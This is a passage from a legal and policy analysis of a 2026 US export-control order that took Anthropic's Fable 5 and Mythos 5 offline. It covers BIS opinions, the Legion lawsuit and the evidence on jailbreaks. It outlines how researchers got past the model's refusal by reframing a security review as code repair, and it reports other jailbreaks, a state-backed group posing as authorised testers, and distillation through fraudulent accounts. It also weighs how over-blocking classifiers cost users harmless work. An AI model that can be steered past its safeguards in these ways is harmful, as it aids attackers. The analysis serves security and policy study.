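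The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered this question in three advisory opinions, letters in which it tells a company how the rules apply to a particular set of facts. In the earliest, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any item to the customer. It added that the provider didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. Sending the customer restricted software or technical manuals, however, would be an export.

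In January 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud company wasn't making deemed exports of customers' controlled files when foreign administrators maintaining its servers might see them. This opinion is the least helpful to Anthropic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing US Export Controls* (2013) notes that BIS did not address a provider that releases controlled technology to any other foreign national. DeButts (2014) adds that a foreign employee's access to controlled technology other than customers' content could still need a licence. A developer's own weights would be such technology. Export Law Blog also found BIS's reasoning poor, because a company can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense.

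The November 2014 opinion concerns a service much closer to a hosted AI model. The company that requested it planned an online store whose customers would run applications on the company's servers instead of downloading them. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS wrote that "there is no export of software" in such an arrangement, even when foreign governments use restricted encryption software, as long as the software stays on a server in the United States. If a foreign ministry could use that software without a licence, it is hard to see why a software developer in Toronto needed one to use Fable 5.

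The opinions don't settle the matter, because each answers one company's question, and the 2009 letter says that different facts may lead to different obligations. BIS could decide that the opinions were wrong, or that a model able to write attack code is too different from Photoshop for the old answer to apply. But companies have relied on the three opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June, Mayer Brown reports. Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the bureau's view had changed.

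### Distillation

Commerce could argue that distillation makes using a model more like receiving it. If a rival can copy some of Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers, then sending those answers abroad in a sense exports the technology. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models this way.

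The Harvard Law Review essay replies by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. Engineers can sometimes do this with a lot of work, yet the regulations don't treat giving someone object code inside the United States as a release of the source code. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly. The comparison works well for the employee in San Francisco. It is weaker for the user in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an export, but Commerce still has the problem that no code left the server.

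Distillation also takes a very large number of queries. That could justify requiring a licence for customers who send suspicious numbers of queries, or for companies with known ties to a rival laboratory. It is not a reason to treat a lawyer who asks the model to tidy up a contract as receiving the technology behind it.

### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of a model's answers may themselves be technology. This avoids the question of whether anyone released the model. The regulations cover certain equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks, and an answer explaining how to build or use them could be information necessary for their development or use. Such an answer reaches the user, and if the user is in Toronto, it has left the country. BIS allowed for this possibility in the 2014 opinion, writing that "there may be export of technology"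 even though no software leaves the server.

A cloud company would normally argue that it isn't responsible for what customers do with its machines. In 2009 BIS agreed that a provider isn't the exporter when a customer sends the results of its computing abroad, but that provider rented out capacity and couldn't see what its customers were running. Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answer, and its safety classifiers check requests and answers as they pass. That makes it harder for Anthropic than for a server rental company to disclaim responsibility for a dangerous answer.

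The argument still covers only some answers. A recipe or a translated letter isn't technology under the regulations. Published information is exempt, so an explanation of a software flaw that anyone can read about online isn't covered either. Anthropic said the flaws in Amazon's report were already known, which would help the company. The working attack code that Fable 5 wrote in one case would be a better example for Commerce, if the code itself wasn't already public.

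To justify banning all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would need to argue that nobody can reliably separate those answers from the rest. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the legality of a blanket ban depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the answers didn't exist yet on June 12, so foreigners had at most potential access to them. It also points out that Lutnick's letter never mentioned answers. He required a licence for the two models by name, so government lawyers would have to defend the order using a theory that isn't in it.

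### What Congress has and has not authorised

The emerging-technology provision gives the commerce secretary power over the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of a technology. Even if the departments had properly identified frontier models as an emerging technology, Commerce would still have to show that a chat session exports the model.

Part of the provision does favour Commerce. Congress wrote that the secretary need not require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers. That implies that the secretary may require one, so Anthropic couldn't avoid a licence requirement merely because Fable 5 was an ordinary commercial product.

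Another part of section 4817, the emerging-technology provision, favours the company. The secretary may not use the provision to control anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects "informational materials" such as books and films from sanctions. Section 4817 therefore adopts by reference a limit on the president's sanctions powers. The Harvard Law Review essay says export controls lack this limit, which is correct only for the military-intelligence rule. If a model's answers are informational materials, as the customer who sued over the order argued, Lutnick couldn't use section 4817 to control them.

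Congress has also considered giving BIS the power that Lutnick assumed it had. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take it as a sign that current law doesn't go that far. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The bill is stronger evidence when read with the three BIS opinions, because the House was trying to change a position that the bureau had taken.

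### Powers that do not depend on an export

Commerce could also reach a hosted service through section 744.6 of the regulations, which Lutnick's letter doesn't appear to have used. That section restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign weapons programmes, whether or not they export anything. In its 2009 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that a cloud provider would need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist, for example, a chemical weapons programme. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended these limits to support for certain military-intelligence users.

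So if Anthropic sold access to a company it knew was working for Chinese military intelligence, it would need a licence even if using a model isn't an export. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials could give Anthropic that awareness by telling it what they suspect. This rule would have suited officials' reported worry about a South Korean telecommunications company with possible links to China. It would not have helped with the jailbreak, which made the model dangerous in the hands of people nobody suspected.

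The Treasury has broader powers over services. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and in 2009 BIS told the cloud provider that it might need Treasury permission to serve certain countries or persons. The Harvard Law Review essay finds that sanctions law would have been an even worse basis than export law for the administration to act against Anthropic's models. The protection for informational materials applies to sanctions too, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

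### The rule on model weights

The United States briefly had a published rule that explicitly covered AI models. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added certain model weights to the control list as entry 4E091. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the best American models and chips. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule.

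On May 13, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS had only stopped enforcing the rule, though many later accounts treat the announcement as the end of it. Most of the rule stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The entry for weights was therefore still there when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June. He didn't cite it, and doing so would have revived a rule that his own department had disowned.

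The control list entry for model weights did not cover the use of a hosted model, even though the officials who wrote it were trying to control AI as thoroughly as they could. BIS deleted the entry in November, although it claimed power over mere use in June. The entry was its only published control on weights, the part of a model it can most clearly regulate. An American developer could now probably send its best model's weights to a company in Germany without a licence, unless it received a letter requiring one.

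### Remote use of chips

The November rule restricts remote access to chips, not to models. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. BIS said in its announcement that it wanted to stop them from getting around the limits on shipments this way.

The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the company doing so knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The section does not treat renting a chip as an export. The licence requirement applies to the physical chip, which everyone agrees BIS can control, and the remote customer is only a reason to require the licence.

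Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (a standard measure of chip speed), or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites. The rule also applies when chips already abroad are put to a new use. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

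BIS had used a similar method before. According to its 2009 opinion, one licence exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran and a few other countries from using the exported machines, including remotely. The condition applied even if a machine's owner used it to provide a service that the regulations didn't cover. BIS conceded that the condition made no sense for a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine was doing the work.

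The November rule has limited effect on hosted models. It clearly applies when a Chinese laboratory rents a thousand chips in Malaysia to train its own model. A Chinese company that sends prompts to an American model also uses computing power, but few customers would send enough prompts to keep hundreds of chips busy. The rule also doesn't seem to cover a model that runs on chips that have never left the United States, because there is no export, re-export or foreign transfer to license.

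BIS could use the same method for models, though. If a developer needed a licence to put its weights on a server abroad, BIS could restrict who may use the model on that server as a condition of the licence. That would give BIS lawful control over hosted access from foreign data centres without a new statute. But BIS would first have to reimpose controls on the weights, and developers could avoid the condition by serving foreign customers from the United States.

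### Legion LegalTech v. United States

An Anthropic customer filed the only known lawsuit against the June order, and Anthropic was not a party to it. The customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, uses Anthropic's models in its business, which is making drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion sued the federal government in Washington on June 23 and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

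Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block its enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the law behind most US sanctions. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the complaint disputed that accessing a model through the cloud amounts to a release of it.

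The strongest claim, about the Export Control Reform Act, raised the question of what counts as an export, and BIS's own opinions on that question favoured Legion. But Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act review that normally lets courts overturn arbitrary or poorly explained agency decisions. Without that exemption, a letter that gave no reasons would be easy to challenge. Legion would instead have had to persuade the judge that Lutnick acted outside his powers altogether, which is harder than showing that he used them badly.

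The court never ruled on any of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July 31 notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was "never just about Legion" and concerned whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process.

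Because Legion dropped the suit, no judge appears to have decided whether the government's withdrawal of the order made the case moot. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and by July there was no order left to set aside and no lost access to restore. But a defendant usually can't end a case just by stopping what it was doing, since it could start again once the case was dismissed. The government would have had to show that it was unlikely to repeat the order. That would have been difficult, because Lutnick had reserved the right in his letter of June 30 to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

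Legion could also have invoked the exception for disputes that are likely to recur but always end too soon for a court to decide. An 18-day order clearly ends too soon, but Legion would have had more difficulty showing that it was itself likely to be harmed again, since that depended on what Anthropic and the government did next. A judge could reasonably have ruled either way, but Legion had its product back and little to gain from paying lawyers to litigate the question.

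A plaintiff who drops a case this early can normally bring it again, so Legion could probably return to court if Lutnick reimposed the controls. It would need an injunction within days for the suit to make any difference. Anthropic would be a stronger plaintiff, because the order was addressed to it and it wouldn't have to prove that it lost access through someone else's compliance. Anthropic didn't sue in June, and the threat of renewed controls now gives it a reason not to.

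## Whether the risk was real and the required change reduced it

The June order may not have made anyone safer, even if it was lawful. Officials feared that people would get past the safeguards on Fable 5 and use the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model. The technique that Amazon's researchers found gave its users little they couldn't get from other models. But British government testers had already got further than Amazon's researchers before the launch, so the wider fear was reasonable.

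### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon doesn't appear to have published its report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gives the fullest account in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic showed her the report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked it to repair the code, and took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

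Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and then check that the repair works. But a script that checks for a flaw can also help an attacker trigger it on an unrepaired system. The "test scripts" she refers to may well include the code that Anthropic describes as demonstrating how to exploit one vulnerability.

Kahn (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She knows the subject well, having helped negotiate export-control exemptions for defensive security work, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But she had signed the open letter against the order, and she saw the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her.

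### The comparison with weaker models

After the order, Anthropic checked whether other models could do the same things. It found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every one of the eight or more models it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

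Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic wanted this result, but the government had seen Amazon's findings and could have repeated the test. The government doesn't appear to have disputed the result publicly.

The comparison is weaker evidence of what else the technique could have unlocked. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, and weaker models could find them too. Such a test can't show whether the technique would have let Fable 5 find flaws that otherwise only a Mythos model can find. The gap in capability could be large, since Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June launch.

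Settling the question would require testing the technique on difficult, undiscovered flaws with both Fable 5 and weaker models. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it hasn't described such a test.

### The government's assessment and the British tests

According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the security think tank CNAS, the administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". The NSA had told the White House that it believed users could remove Fable 5's safeguards. Neither the NSA nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a technical assessment or a comparison with other models.

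CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to dangerous abilities were "on the immediate horizon". Anthropic's comparison doesn't refute this, because officials were worried about what people would find next.

The best public evidence for that worry came from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the final version of Fable 5 before its release. Its testers developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities within a few hours, according to the trade publication SC Media. After about two days, they had extended it to tasks that the model carries out on its own in many steps. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, tested Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of Fable's safeguards and got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days.

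Anthropic had disclosed the British result itself when it launched the model, CNAS notes. In the same document, Anthropic called breaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It also reported that it had found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of internal and external testing, according to CyberScoop. The British result is compatible with these statements if the institute's technique worked only on a limited range of requests. The institute's staff are also unusually skilled, and most criminals would need much longer.

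Three days before the order, anyone could read in the launch documents that experts were able to get past the safeguards. The risk was real, but Amazon's report added little evidence of it.

### What the new classifier does

A safety classifier typically scores each request or answer for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, because a prompt that barely gets past the classifier usually unlocks only something in the margin.

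In a July post, Anthropic sorted the cyber uses of Fable 5 into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers are meant to block all of these.
- High-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as writing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic expects to block these too, until it can better verify who is asking.
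- Low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and repairing simple or already identified flaws. The classifiers aren't meant to block these, though they sometimes do.

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the last two groups, which supports Anthropic's description of the technique as minor. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic called it routine defensive work but also lists writing exploits as high-risk.

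Anthropic says the new classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop reported 99.9%, more than the company claimed. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording.

Those details matter because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That many attempts would also make the account easier to spot, but only if Anthropic was watching for them.

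Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration in Anthropic's comparison. Someone who repeats Amazon's requests may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its safeguards block them. The block would matter more for flaws that Fable 5 could find but Opus 4.8 could not.

### CAISI's tests

Anthropic says the CAISI researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own statement, and press accounts such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attribute the verdict to Anthropic. Outsiders therefore don't know what CAISI tried, for how long, or what got through.

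CAISI's testers can find serious faults. Anthropic says that they and the British institute found universal jailbreaks in its safeguards during earlier work with the company. Their approval therefore has some value as evidence, if Anthropic reports it accurately.

But the praise also covers the old safeguards, which officials had considered weak enough to justify taking the model offline. A US official had separately told Axios that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes. Perhaps the testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed. That would have been a good reason to ask for a new classifier, but a weaker reason to shut the model down worldwide.

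### What the false alarms cost

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but hasn't published how many more. Before the change, its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to company data cited by Tech Jacks Solutions. That figure counts mistakes and correct blocks together.

Even a small error rate is a problem when attackers' requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 10 million coding requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It would stop 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, or roughly 1,000 false alarms for every attacker's request it caught. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 100 false alarms for each one caught.

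If each false alarm delayed a programmer by two minutes, users would lose more than 3,000 hours a day. That could be justified if the 99 blocked requests would otherwise have helped someone shut down a hospital, but not if the attackers could get the same answers from Opus 4.8.

Even the launch version blocked a lot of harmless work. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from about 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The biology and chemistry classifiers probably caused most of this drop, so it is better evidence of how much harmless work a wide margin can block than of what the new cyber classifier did. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned in July, some users complained of more restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

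Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it did, and that the organisations most in need of help will suffer most because few will ever qualify for Mythos. She also thinks other American developers now have a reason to make their safeguards oversensitive, so that the government doesn't single them out.

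Some of these drawbacks can be temporary. Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then later spent several weeks rewriting the rules for which uses it allows. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the safeguards. The same reasoning could justify a crude cyber classifier in July, provided the company narrowed it later.

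### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get its level.

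| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None for the reported flaws, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Several flaws, but similar tasks |
| Ease of use | How little effort and skill with AI models an attack needs | A simple request, then several manual steps |
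| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Confidential at first, public within days |

A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at level 0, so on Anthropic's evidence this bypass wouldn't count as even a low-severity jailbreak. The technique would score well above zero on some of the other criteria, so the result depends almost entirely on the capability gain score. Anthropic's comparison is the only published evidence on capability gain.

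Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This rule is sensible for judging a particular answer, but it could make assessors overlook a technique that researchers had tried only on easy targets. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise a rating if they think the formula underestimates the danger, though they can't lower it. Officials could have argued for a higher rating in June, though they would have had to say what else they thought the technique could do.

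The British institute's jailbreak would probably score higher on capability gain and breadth, since it worked for exploiting flaws as well as finding them. It would score low on discoverability if the institute kept the details confidential. The government may therefore have issued its order in response to the less serious of two known techniques.

CNAS proposes a similar test with a useful addition it calls depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. That would remove the main weakness of the June comparison, which was that the developer ran it.

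The scale is no longer only Anthropic's. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks similar to CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. No US agency appears to have committed to using it.

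Anthropic has also opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme's openness, because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may warn other developers about the same technique. It adds that most developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

### Later tests of the safeguards

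The nonprofit FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after the new classifier was added. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreak methods into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an expert. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

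*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Random attacks alone produced 63 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper estimates that an attacker using the same tools would probably have to spend over $14,000 to find one for Fable 5, if one exists, compared with $58 for Grok.

This is the best independent evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are strong compared with those of its rivals. It doesn't show that the June change made them stronger, because Timm and colleagues didn't test Fable 5 before the change, and the older Opus 4.8 also withstood every attack. A narrow technique like Amazon's wouldn't have counted as universal. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and tasks in which the model acts on its own. The British institute had developed a powerful adaptive method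 in February, and the institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 extended to such tasks.

Evidence from actual use is less reassuring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after answering. On Fable 5, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Since June, it had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The researchers, most of them presumably Anthropic staff, don't link this misuse to Amazon's technique, but it shows that people were getting past Anthropic's other defences.

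A false alarm from such a system harms users less than one from a blocking classifier, because the user has already received an answer. For the same reason, the system can't stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user, but it can help Anthropic close an attacker's account and improve its other classifiers.

### Whether blocking one technique was enough

The White House had reportedly wanted much more than a fix for one technique. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) summarises a WIRED report that officials told Anthropic to make Fable impossible to jailbreak before it could return. Security experts said nobody could do that. Officials lifted the order anyway, so they evidently accepted less than they had demanded.

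Anthropic later relaxed part of the restriction. On September 1 it released Fable 5.1, whose hacking abilities are at least as strong as those of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says that all users may search source code for vulnerabilities, though the safeguards still target riskier uses. These safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but this does not rule out less serious ones.

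No public order followed. Officials may have examined the new safeguards privately and found them adequate, or they may have decided that finding flaws was less dangerous than they had thought in June. Either way, less than three months after the government had Fable 5 withdrawn, the public could use a more capable model for much of the work that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

Blocking Amazon's technique therefore did little to reduce the danger officials feared. It closed one route to abilities that other models already offered, but someone could still find another route to the abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic's promises to share information with the government and the team it said would watch for jailbreak reports around the clock address that danger more directly. The company was already working with government testers, so it might have agreed to these measures without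 being shut down, but the order probably made it agree sooner.

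## Whether limits on foreign sales keep a capability from rivals

Lutnick also justified the June order as a way to keep the two Anthropic models from foreign military intelligence. A limit on foreign sales can keep a capability from a rival under four conditions:

- Few other developers have a model with the same capability.
- The developer can withhold the model from people it doesn't want to serve.
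- The developer can tell who those people are.
- The rival can't do nearly as well with a weaker model that it can get elsewhere.

In June, Anthropic could withhold its models, but it couldn't tell which users were foreign, and rivals could already get something almost as good for many tasks.

Rivals also want models for different purposes. An intelligence service may want to use a model for a few weeks to find flaws in a power company's software, while a competing developer may want to copy it. A limit that prevents copying may do little to stop the intelligence service from using the model.

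### How scarce the capability was

The June order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order therefore did little for national security. He cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which models attacked a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from the spring, had succeeded more often.

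If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times with GPT-5.5 would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, each failure might alert the defenders, so the difference between the models matters more than this calculation suggests. Mythos 5 was also newer than the model in Cody's comparison and presumably better. GPT-5.5 was probably a fair substitute for Fable 5 with its safeguards running, but not for Mythos 5.

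The government could also have dealt with GPT-5.5 by sending OpenAI a letter, but it has no such power over Chinese developers. The security executives who protested in June said China's models were only months behind. On July 17, 38 days after Fable 5 came out, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to matching it. The Chinese magazine article *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026) places DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, among the ten most capable models in the world.

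American developers moved ahead again in September with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The best Chinese and open-weight models probably still trail these models by some months, but the gap changes with every release and differs between tasks. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also describes Chinese models as lagging, and blames China's weakness in making chips. General ability is a poor guide to hacking ability, so Kimi K3's results don't show that it can do what Mythos 5 can.

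A limit on foreign sales can delay rivals, but perhaps not for long. If open-weight models trail by six months, a restriction that starts on launch day keeps the capability from rivals for about six months at most. Defenders could use that time to find and patch flaws before attackers had an equally good model. In June most defenders couldn't do this, because Anthropic had to switch the models off for them too.

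### Whether a developer can hold a model back

Cody thinks export controls suit chips far better than models. Chips are heavy, hard to smuggle in bulk, and made by few companies, while a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds. He accepts that limits on the most advanced chipmaking machines have slowed China.

He is right about weights that somebody has published or stolen, but customers of Fable 5 never received the weights, so they had no copy to use when Anthropic switched the model off. Chip controls are also less effective than his comparison implies. The House committee found that China lawfully buys large numbers of advanced AI chips and gets around the limits on others by using them through the cloud. It also found that China remained the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions.

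Distillation is a more serious problem for a developer that does not release its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude this way. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of them may have looked like ordinary customers' accounts.

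These figures come from a company that wants tighter controls on China, and they measure how much the three developers collected, not how much it improved their models. But they are strong evidence that refusing to sell to Chinese companies does not keep them from getting a model's answers.

Withdrawing a model stops rivals from collecting more from it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order arrived, which must have limited what anyone could copy. But a rival could keep what it had already gathered and resume when the model returned on July 1.

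### Whether a developer can tell who is using a model

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but in November 2025 it said with high confidence that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in an operation it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including government agencies, chemical makers, and finance and technology companies. Anthropic estimated that the tool did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only four to six points in each attack. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a security company carrying out authorised tests.

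Cody concludes that no export rule could have prevented this. A licence requirement wouldn't stop people who lie about who they are. But because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could investigate the operation afterwards and estimate how much of the work Claude had done, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running a downloaded copy. Monitoring what accounts do therefore seems to protect better than asking where their owners come from, though it may work only after some damage is done.

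No developer appears to have announced since June that it can verify nationality in real time. US export law doesn't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so a developer would need to check some users' immigration papers as well as passports. A business customer may also have hundreds of employees using one account, or may build Claude into a product and pass on requests from its own customers. The developer would then have to trust that company's checks.

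Anthropic never had to solve this problem, because Lutnick exempted whole organisations and then withdrew the order. Organisations are easier for developers to check than individuals, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September only to a set of US organisations. This method suits a product with a hundred or so customers, but it would be hard to use for a mass-market product like Fable 5.

### What the shutdown cost customers

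Little is known about what customers lost, beyond how long they went without the models. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published figures for lost sales, customers who left, or security work that stopped.

Legion LegalTech, the legal software company, made the most specific claim of harm, but it dropped its lawsuit before it had to prove any loss. It also had a legal reason to describe the damage in the strongest terms, because it had planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which courts normally grant only to a party facing irreparable harm.

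Cody writes that the order gave OpenAI an advantage and cut American defenders off from one of Anthropic's best tools. Defenders plainly did lose access. To illustrate the loss, he says Project Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities with the same model, Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, so an earlier model must have found nearly all of them. The number shows how useful such models can be, but it doesn't measure what defenders lost in June.

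OpenAI's advantage is plausible too, though Cody gives no figures for customers who changed supplier. Customers could keep working without leaving Anthropic, because the order didn't cover its older model, Opus 4.8. Some who depended on Fable 5 for difficult work may have switched to OpenAI permanently, while others probably used Opus 4.8 for three weeks and then returned to Fable 5.

It is just as hard to say how much the shutdown increased interest in home-grown models. Some European lawmakers said it showed that the EU needed its own AI, but this political argument is not evidence that anyone bought a European model. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, reports that developers around the world were turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper than American ones. It does not give as a reason that Washington had made American models unreliable.

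More foreign customers will probably keep a second supplier, but this is still a prediction. Chinese models now carry a similar risk. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before China had published any rules, advised companies whose products depend on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider.

### China's draft of October 16

Gradient Flow gave that advice because Chinese officials had been meeting in private since June to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's best models. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which involved companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

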